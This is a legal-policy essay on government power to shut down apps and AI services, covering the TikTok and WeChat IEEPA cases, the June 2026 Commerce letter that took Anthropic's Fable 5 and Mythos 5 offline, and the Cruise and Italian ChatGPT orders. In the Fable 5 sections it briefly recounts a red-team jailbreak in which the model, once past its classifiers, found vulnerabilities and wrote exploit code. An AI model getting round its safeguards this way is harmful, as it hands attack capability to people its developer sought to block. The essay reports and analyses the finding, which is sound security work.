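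On August 6, 2020, President Trump issued orders against two Chinese apps, WeChat and TikTok. WeChat, a messaging and payment app, had 19 million users in the United States, according to WGBH's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration's U.S. WeChat Ban* (2020). TikTok had more than 100 million. Both orders relied on an emergency he had declared in May 2019, in Executive Order 13873, over foreign adversaries that exploit weaknesses in communications technology.

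On September 18 the Commerce Department published lists of prohibited transactions. App stores would have to stop distributing TikTok on September 27. From November 12, American companies would be barred from hosting it, speeding up its delivery or carrying its traffic under contract. The department stressed that it was regulating only deals between businesses and that users could keep exchanging videos, but the app would have stopped working without hosting.

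In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the plaintiffs were WeChat users in the United States, not the company that owned the app. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the WeChat ban on September 19, the day before it was due to begin, with an injunction that the law firm O'Melveny described as nationwide. She found "serious questions" under the First Amendment, as IOL's *Federal court issues preliminary injunction halting Trump administration's ban of WeChat* reported. Many Chinese speakers relied on the app to reach relatives in China, where most Western messaging apps are blocked. Beeler accepted that the government's security interest was significant but thought the government had offered little evidence that a complete ban would serve that interest. The Justice Department gave her more evidence and asked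 her to suspend the injunction during an appeal, according to Goldman's *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO*. She refused in October, and so did the appeals court.

TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). Judge Carl Nichols heard argument on September 27 and suspended the app-store ban hours before it was due to start. Three TikTok creators had sued separately in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), where Judge Wendy Beetlestone suspended the whole list of prohibited transactions nationwide on October 30. Nichols did the same on December 7, in case an appeals court lifted Beetlestone's injunction.

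The government argued in both cases that it was regulating commerce and that any effect on videos and messages was incidental. Both judges rejected the argument, but they interpreted "indirectly" differently. Nichols thought a regulation could be called indirect only in relation to its goals. He found two goals in the government's own documents, which were to stop Americans' data from reaching China and to stop Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans. The Commerce Department had defined the data as "text, images, video, and audio", so both goals concerned information. Nichols compared this with closing the *New York Times*. The government might be able to close the paper if it were smuggling drugs with its deliveries, but it could not stop the news by forbidding companies to sell the paper ink.

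Beetlestone considered the measure's effect enough to block it. Before 1988, she noted, the government had routinely defended restrictions on books and films as incidental to trade sanctions, and Congress had added the word "indirectly" to end this practice. The government warned that her reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone". She replied that Congress had already created one. Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, called her injunction extraordinary because it blocked a President's use of national security emergency powers.

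Nichols also faulted the Commerce Department for ignoring an obvious alternative. Another government body was already negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business, yet the ban would have taken effect even if ByteDance had sold it. Challengers can raise the same objection against any agency that carries out a President's IEEPA order, and an agency that acts within days is especially likely to have failed to consider alternatives.

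No appeals court decided whether Nichols or Beetlestone had read the Berman Amendment correctly. President Biden revoked both of Trump's orders in June 2021, and Congress dealt with TikTok by statute in 2024.

### Why users and creators could sue

Douglas Marland, Cosette Rinab and Alec Chambers, the creators in the Pennsylvania case, had not received an order. Each had between 1.8 and 2.7 million followers on TikTok. Rinab earned $5,000 to $10,000 for each video she made for fashion brands and other companies, and a chewing-gum brand had paid Chambers $12,000 for one video.

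The creators could sue because the Administrative Procedure Act lets anyone harmed by such an action go to court. The President is not an agency under that act, so they challenged the Commerce Department's list rather than his order. The government argued that IEEPA left oversight to Congress alone, but Beetlestone found nothing in the statute to support this.

The creators also had to show harm that money could not repair. In September, Beetlestone had refused their request to block the app-store ban, partly because they hadn't shown such harm from a violation of IEEPA. The November prohibitions would have shut TikTok down entirely and ended the creators' work there. The creators could not have recovered the lost income because the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow claims for damages.

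Beetlestone's injunction covered the whole country mainly because the creators needed their followers, and a hosting company could not keep the app running for those people while cutting off everyone else. The Supreme Court has since limited nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which generally allows a judge to order only what gives the plaintiffs themselves complete relief. Beetlestone's reasoning largely meets that test, because the creators needed a working app to get complete relief.

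Customers of an AI service could therefore challenge a shutdown under IEEPA even if the developer, which might depend on government contracts, decided not to sue. A business that had built its product on the model would be in much the same position as the TikTok creators.

### What the tariff ruling leaves

In *Learning Resources*, the tariff case decided on February 20, 2026, all six justices in the Supreme Court's majority relied on IEEPA's wording. The act describes the President's powers with nine verbs, such as "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", and none of them ordinarily means to tax. The act also lets the President regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so that clause would be partly unconstitutional if "regulate" included taxing.

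The Court declined to define the outer limits of the power to "regulate" imports. It described the statute's nine verbs as covering measures such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, citing an order that kept out diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. The government had argued that a President who can ban imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them, but the Court answered that a tax differs in kind from a ban. A shutdown order would rest on "prohibit", so the holding does little to weaken it.

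The major questions doctrine could give a developer a better argument. When Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it to the tariffs, they gave weight to the fact that no President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the half century since Congress passed it. A developer could make the same point about an order that closed much of the AI industry. Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented, and Kavanaugh would not have applied the doctrine to a foreign-affairs statute like IEEPA.

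If this division held, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably demand clear authority for a very large shutdown, and the dissenters would probably not. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, who rejected the tariffs without relying on the doctrine, would cast the deciding votes. Their votes are hard to predict. Gorsuch pointed out that they had read other emergency statutes broadly, including the law invoked to cancel student debt.

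The tariffs stayed in force for months after the first court ruled against them because the lower courts suspended their own rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The TikTok prohibitions, by contrast, never took effect.

### The rules on foreign technology

Executive Order 13873 remained in effect after the cases against the two apps ended. It lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit transactions in information and communications technology if a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct the supplier and the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk. In rules issued in January 2021, the department listed China and Russia among the adversaries. Under those rules, the department normally sends a company an initial determination and considers the company's reply before making a final decision.

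The department first used this process to ban a company's products in June 2024, against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Antivirus programs have deep access to the computers they protect, and officials argued that the Russian government could exploit this access. The company had to stop new sales in the United States by July 20 and stop updating its customers' software by September 29. The ban did not cover Kaspersky's threat reports, training courses and purely informational consulting, so it avoided conflict with the Berman Amendment. The Justice Department had referred Kaspersky to Commerce in 2021, so the ban was not an emergency measure in the ordinary sense.

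In January 2025 the department used the same authority against a whole class of products. Its rule on connected vehicles bars certain communications and automated-driving software with a Chinese or Russian link from cars of model year 2027 onward, and related communications hardware from model year 2030. The department published a draft and took comments before issuing the rule. Software inside a car's control system is much easier to regulate than a video app, because drivers don't use it to exchange information with people abroad.

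IEEPA itself does not require such long procedures. The President could sign a separate order against one company under the same emergency, as he did with TikTok, but that order could face the objections that defeated the TikTok order.

### Are a model's answers informational materials?

IEEPA's power to stop a hosted AI model may depend on whether the Berman Amendment protects the model's answers. The statute's list of protected materials is open-ended and covers every format, and most of what a chatbot produces is text or images. The wording does not require a human author. In the TikTok case, the government did not dispute that users' posts were informational materials. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, describes both the models and their outputs as arguably protected. Legion Legaltech, a company that sued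 over the order, has made that argument in court.

The best argument on the other side comes from a Treasury regulation on Iran sanctions, which denies protection to materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction and to services that help create them. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the regulation. The court distinguished mass-produced materials, which the government may not regulate, from materials made to one buyer's specifications, which it may. A chatbot's answer doesn't exist until a user asks for it, and the model generates it for that user.

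The TikTok judges were less favorable to the government on this point. Nichols thought the regulation went too far, because a rule about services can still be aimed at the information they produce. Beetlestone was bound by *Amirnazmi* but read it in light of its purpose of protecting the "robust exchange" of information. She held that closing a platform used by hundreds of millions of people threatened that exchange, whether or not the videos already existed. A developer could make the same argument about closing a popular chatbot, though chatbot users mostly receive private answers instead of publishing to one another.

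Much would also depend on why the government acted. Suppose it wanted to stop a model from writing code that breaks into power companies. Under Nichols's approach, this would resemble closing the newspaper for smuggling, provided officials consistently cited the attacks as the reason in the record. If the record also included complaints about the model's political answers, the order would have the defect that defeated the TikTok ban. Under Beetlestone's approach, even a carefully written order might fail because it would also cut users off from millions of harmless answers.

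The statute's text favors protecting a model's ordinary answers, but the government has a serious counterargument in *Amirnazmi*. The exception for personal communications would help a developer less, because Nichols interpreted it as excluding exchanges in which one participant pays another, and subscribers pay the company whose model answers them.

IEEPA's exemption for informational materials may be more likely to cover published model weights than a chatbot's answers. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model receives the same file, which makes it look mass-produced under *Amirnazmi*. The government would reply that the file is a working tool and not something people read.

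### Three AI systems

A hosted model from a Chinese company such as DeepSeek fits IEEPA best. The company is foreign and has an interest in its own service. The emergency declared in 2019 already covers threats of this kind, so the President could act without a new declaration. He could bar American app stores, cloud companies and payment firms from dealing with the company. He could not switch off servers in China, and people could still reach them unless internet providers blocked the traffic. The developer or its American users would sue under the Berman Amendment, and the 2020 rulings would give them a good chance of an early injunction.

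DeepSeek also publishes model weights under a license that lets anyone use them. An American company that runs a downloaded copy sends nothing to China and owes DeepSeek nothing. DeepSeek's copyright might count as a foreign interest in that copy, since the statute covers "any interest", but it is a weak basis for an order against a business with no other foreign connection.

The President could use IEEPA to prohibit an American model's provider from serving particular foreign countries or people if he found a threat from abroad. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June 2026 order, which Commerce issued under export-control law. It cites the Berman Amendment and notes that Executive Order 13873 was written for imports and that Treasury has no equivalent of Commerce's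 letter to a single company. The last objection matters less in an emergency, because the President can sign an order that names a company. A prohibition limited to foreigners would leave Americans free to use the model, unless the provider could not separate the two groups and withdrew it from everyone.

Foreign investors in an AI developer would give the President less leverage over it. He could freeze a hostile investor's shares, but under ordinary corporate law a shareholder owns part of the company, not its servers or model weights. Treasury normally treats a company as blocked only if blocked persons own at least half of it. Treasury can still freeze an American organization's assets, however. In December 2001 it froze those of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, after finding that the charity acted for Hamas, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision in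 2003. Treasury could do the same to an AI developer if officials could show that it was working for a foreign power.

IEEPA offers almost nothing against a wholly domestic deployment, in which an American company runs its own model on American servers for American customers. If foreign hackers gained access to an account, the President could forbid the company to serve them, but everyone else could keep using the model. If the danger came from American criminals or from the model's own behavior, the threat would lack the foreign source the act requires. The President might point to the imported chips in the data center. But even a court that deferred to him on the emergency would have to find a foreign interest in the property, and a Taiwanese manufacturer ordinarily keeps no interest in a chip that an American company has bought and paid for.

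## The export-control letter that took two AI models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models from everyone, including Americans, with a single letter to the company. Export-control law seems no better suited than IEEPA to stopping an American company from serving American customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

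### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 ran on the same model, its safeguards were the main barrier to attackers using those abilities.

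Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way around its safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

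At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world without a license from his department. He threatened civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cited a copy seen by Bloomberg. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

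Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The shutdown took more than 90 minutes. Willison (2026), a software developer, could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m. and wrote a script that sent it a message about once a minute. The model last answered just before 9:58 and was unavailable a minute later, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models kept working.

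### When access came back

Some reports said Fable 5 had returned well before it did. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Returns With Nationality Controls* (2026) dated its return to about June 18, with checks on users' nationality, and Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* also described a restored model with such checks. Neither Anthropic's nor Lutnick's statements support this. Lutnick's letter of June 26 eased restrictions only on Mythos 5, and Anthropic announced on June 30 that Fable 5 would be available again the next day.

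| Date | Government action | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | None | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| June 12 | License required for all foreign nationals | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Requirement dropped for listed organizations | Off | Approved for a set of US organizations |
| June 30 | Controls lifted | Off | Available to those organizations |
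| July 1 | None | Back for the public | Access restored |

Lutnick wrote on June 26 that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that the company had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He attached a list of trusted organizations that could use Mythos 5 without a license. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it.

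By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to future models and their safeguards, notify them of serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation rather than resulting from the letter.

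### How one letter binds a company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require licenses for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the detailed rules. BIS usually publishes a rule that applies to every exporter of a listed item. It can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for particular transactions. That requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment.

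BIS had used these letters mainly for chips. In August 2022, one barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China without a license. The letter was a stopgap until that October, when BIS published a general rule on such chips that also bound Nvidia's competitors.

Few people have to agree before BIS sends an "is informed" letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). Congress had no part in the decision either.

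One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick based the order on this finding, citing a risk that such services would use or obtain the models, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported. He did not describe the evidence, and Anthropic said he gave no details of the security concern.

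Section 744.22 fits the order badly because it concerns the military intelligence services of a few countries, while the order covered people such as a nurse in Portugal or a graduate student in Ohio on a visa. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the finding some factual basis but considered a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The section does not obviously authorize such a broad precaution, though officials could sensibly answer that spies lie about where they come from, so a ban on named countries would be easy to evade.

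The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, is part of ECRA. It authorizes controls, including interim ones, on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and it expressly mentions informing a person that a license is required. But officials must first identify the technology through a process that includes other agencies and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick on June 18 whether his department had done this and, if not, how it could skip the step. If a court held that identification must come first, Commerce could not use this provision in the first days of an emergency unless it had already identified the technology.

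The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. Under ECRA, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export, and the regulations treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Showing controlled chip designs to an engineer from India in a Texas office is therefore legally an export to India. Permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under the rule, so an engineer with a green card could see the designs freely.

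Challenging such an order in court is unusually hard. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts most of Commerce's actions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking and judicial review provisions. The TikTok creators used the review provisions to stop the 2020 ban. Someone harmed by an "is informed" letter instead has to show that it violates the Constitution or that Commerce acted outside its powers altogether. The Supreme Court defined the second kind of claim very narrowly in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The challenger ordinarily has to identify a specific statutory prohibition that the agency violated.

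The exemption covers only functions that Commerce exercises under ECRA, which deals with exports and transfers. If using Fable 5 is not an export, a challenger could argue that the exemption does not apply because Lutnick was not exercising a function under the act. Whether the order was lawful and whether the exemption covered it would then both depend on what counts as an export.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

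Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its users never download it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be trying to control: the model weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

Export law fits the model weights best, because they are the technology itself and sending them abroad would plainly be an export. But the weights stay on the servers when people use a hosted model, so a control on them would not affect ordinary customers. Inside the United States, it would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign researchers. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could keep out some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick's letter had this effect for two weeks.

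The models' answers do cross borders. The regulations cover "technology", which ECRA defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thought it at least arguable that, if some hacking tools are controlled items, an answer explaining how to build one might be controlled technology. That argument would justify a rule against particular answers more easily than a ban on every answer, including help with a spreadsheet. Mayer Brown noted that the regulations use the stricter word "required" where the statute has "necessary", and that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item for which the models were needed. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that he placed the requirement on the models by name and did not mention their output.

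The remaining argument rests on access, and Commerce's own past positions weaken it. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS had also issued advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The industry relied on them, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under these opinions, a company that hosts software on an American server and lets foreigners use it has exported nothing if they cannot download the software and receive no code or controlled technology.

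Commerce's best reply is that competitors can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied capabilities this way. If enough access lets someone copy a model, giving access starts to look like releasing the model. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to source code, which programmers write and people can read, and object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read. An engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

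The analogy is good but incomplete, because distilling a model may be much more practical than reconstructing source code, and a copied capability can be more valuable than a copied file. But distillation takes a very large number of requests, so the risk of it would support limits on heavy or suspicious use, or on competing laboratories, more readily than a ban on a Canadian who asks a few questions a day.

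The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for widely disseminated software. This defense looks weak for Fable 5, because Anthropic has never published the model's weights. It would be much stronger for the publisher of an open-weight model.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would amend ECRA to let BIS require licenses when foreign entities use controlled items over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby News, *Remote Access Security Act*). It was still there in early August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to put three export-control bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment into the annual defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*), but not the Remote Access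 Security Act.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the House vote as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. However, courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, and some members may have meant only to remove doubt. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would still have to establish that a particular model is a controlled item, because Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a license requirement for remote access to controlled items.

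In November 2026, BIS acted on its own, releasing a rule that requires a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center worldwide that the exporter knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS may also impose the requirement by informing a company directly, much as Lutnick informed Anthropic. The rule regulates chip shipments according to how the data center will use the chips, but it does not treat logging in to a server as an export. It narrows the old position on cloud services without deciding the question that the June letter raised.

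### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government's public account came mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. In his account, officials reluctantly resorted to the letter after Anthropic refused to either fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

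Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, disputes nearly all of this. Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had told customers at launch that it probably could not rule out jailbreaks entirely, and it argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow one would halt new releases across the industry if regulators applied the standard to everybody.

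Anthropic's later tests gave the argument more support. It reported that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code exploiting one of them. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the result. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

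That last claim is awkward for Commerce, because Kessler told the House committee that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI was the office that did such assessments. If CAISI thought well of the original safeguards, either someone else must have judged the risk too high or officials must have concluded that even strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

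The second possibility is not unreasonable. Anthropic's tests show that this jailbreak gave an attacker nothing special, but not that the next one would be equally harmless. Anthropic itself considered the model beneath Fable 5's safeguards the best in the world at breaking into software. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX because two crashes might have shared a cause, before it had identified any defect. An official who took the same view in June could have stopped Fable 5 first and investigated afterwards.

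The order also fell short of aviation practice, in which the FAA grounds every aircraft with the suspected defect, whoever flies it. Commerce acted against one company, although other models could reportedly do the same things, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. The administration also had a history of conflict with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had tried to have Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk in February, celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. A federal judge has held that the measures against Anthropic in that earlier dispute were unlawful retaliation for its speech. Nobody has shown that Lutnick shared Hegseth's motives, but the letter was confidential and stated no evidence, so outsiders have little basis for judging.

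Reactions outside the two camps were mostly critical of the process. Willison introduced Anthropic's statement with "Well this is nuts". Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible on its face but objected that the letter rested on contested facts and set no standard. Reddie called export controls a blunt tool, though he also suggested that cutting off everyone may have served Anthropic politically. The four members of Congress asked whether officials had first told the company to fix the problem, how much time they had given it, and what it would have to do to have the requirement lifted. Sacks had already given his account of whether officials first asked for a fix. Anthropic did not mention a request or a refusal in its June 12 statement.

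### The customer who sued

Anthropic complied and did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes AI tools that draft motions, discovery requests and other court documents. It had built its platform around Fable 5 and employed Canadians who worked from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the directive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It also planned to seek a preliminary injunction.

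According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the order went beyond both ECRA and IEEPA, and that the models were informational materials, the category that had protected TikTok. To support an early injunction, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would gain ground that it could never recover.

Legion would have had trouble with the part of its case about its American staff. Lutnick's letter had barred Legion's Canadian developers from the model, so the government caused that harm directly. The American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and the government could have argued that this was Anthropic's doing. Legion could have replied that the result was predictable because the letter gave Anthropic about an hour and a half to comply. Courts sometimes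 hold the government responsible for a private company's predictable reaction.

Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the controls. The suit had lasted about two weeks. As with the CDC's mask order, the controls ended before any court had finally ruled on the power behind them, and here not even a trial judge had ruled.

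### Officials who expect to use it again

When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No statute requires such approval. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had created a voluntary arrangement in which developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

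The letter made the voluntary June arrangement harder for developers to refuse. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who stay outside the arrangement, and that the industry is now aware of this. At least one other developer was already cooperating. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The developer, which Mayer Brown quotes but does not name, called this a "short-term step".

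Members of both parties disliked this way of governing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

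By early December 2026, no second letter to an AI developer about access to its models had become public. The letters are confidential, so this is limited evidence of restraint. The public learned of the June letter when Anthropic announced it. A developer that received a similar warning before a launch might delay the launch and say nothing.

### Why the letter worked

The order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled access to both models and decided to obey. The Commerce Department could not shut them down itself. If Anthropic had refused, the department could have sought penalties, which under ECRA include up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation, but a prosecution would have taken months while the models kept running. Anthropic considered the order wrong but had good reason to obey, because openly breaking the law would have endangered its managers, its cloud contracts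 and its business with governments. A small developer with few assets in the United States might weigh those risks differently.

The letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving American citizens and permanent residents, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not identify them. A provider that verified its customers' identity could comply with the next such letter and keep its American service open. That would hardly matter if the danger were Chinese military intelligence. But if the danger were an American criminal, or a model causing harm unprompted, the order would leave most of the problem in place.

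Providers probably won't be able to separate users this cleanly for some time. Much of the traffic to a model comes from other companies' software, which sends requests automatically on behalf of employees and customers of many nationalities. National Law Review advised businesses to look for hidden connections of this kind, including systems that switch to the newest model by default. Until providers can sort this traffic by nationality, an order aimed at foreigners will tend to cut off everyone. Commerce can then spare American hospitals or software companies only by exempting them by name, as it did for the organizations on its June 26 list.

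The order also depended on the developer being American. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, makes Kimi K2.7, which according to Anthropic could reproduce everything in the Amazon report. The license requirement on Anthropic's exports did not affect that model, so anyone who wanted Fable 5 only for what the report described could have used Kimi K2.7 throughout the 18 days.

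## Regulators that have stopped AI products under ordinary law

The Commerce Department had to treat the use of Fable 5 as an export because no federal agency licenses AI models. Regulators can act more easily when they already supervise a product or enforce a legal duty on the company behind it. In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles took a fleet of driverless taxis off the road, and the Italian data protection authority blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. Neither regulator needed an emergency declaration, and both orders took effect immediately.

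### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under state permits. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24, the California DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and public operation. It acted because of safety concerns and because Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023).

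The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four provisions of the state's regulations. Three allow the department to act if it finds the vehicles unsafe for the public, if the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information, or if the manufacturer's conduct makes testing an unreasonable risk. Under the fourth, the department must suspend a testing permit immediately when safety on the road requires it.

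The suspension had no end date. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps and would not restore the permits until it was satisfied that the company had completed them. Cruise therefore had to persuade the regulator before it could resume driverless operation, whereas in court the state would have had to prove its case. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver.

The California Public Utilities Commission also had authority over the taxis. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the San Francisco City Attorney welcomed the DMV's decision and again urged the commission to reverse its approval of an unlimited expansion. Cruise needed both agencies' permission to carry paying passengers without a driver, so either could stop the service. Veto points, which slow down a new statute, therefore made this shutdown easier.

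The DMV's order had no force in Texas or Arizona, where Cruise also operated. Two days after the order, the company voluntarily paused its driverless cars nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 of them to change their software. It never got its California driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had power over ChatGPT under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, although it had never licensed the product. The GDPR covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, and Article 58 lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data.

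On March 20, 2023, a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' personal data and queries. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. He signed the order alone, as an urgent measure, and the authority's other members ratified it on April 8. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings behind the order. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and nothing kept out children under 13.

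The order was about data, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate. Its managers met the regulator by video on April 5, and on April 11 Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine conditions. By April 30, OpenAI had to meet the first seven, which included a public notice about training data, tools for objecting to the use of one's data, and an age check for Italian users. The other two, a plan for stronger age verification and a publicity campaign, could follow later.

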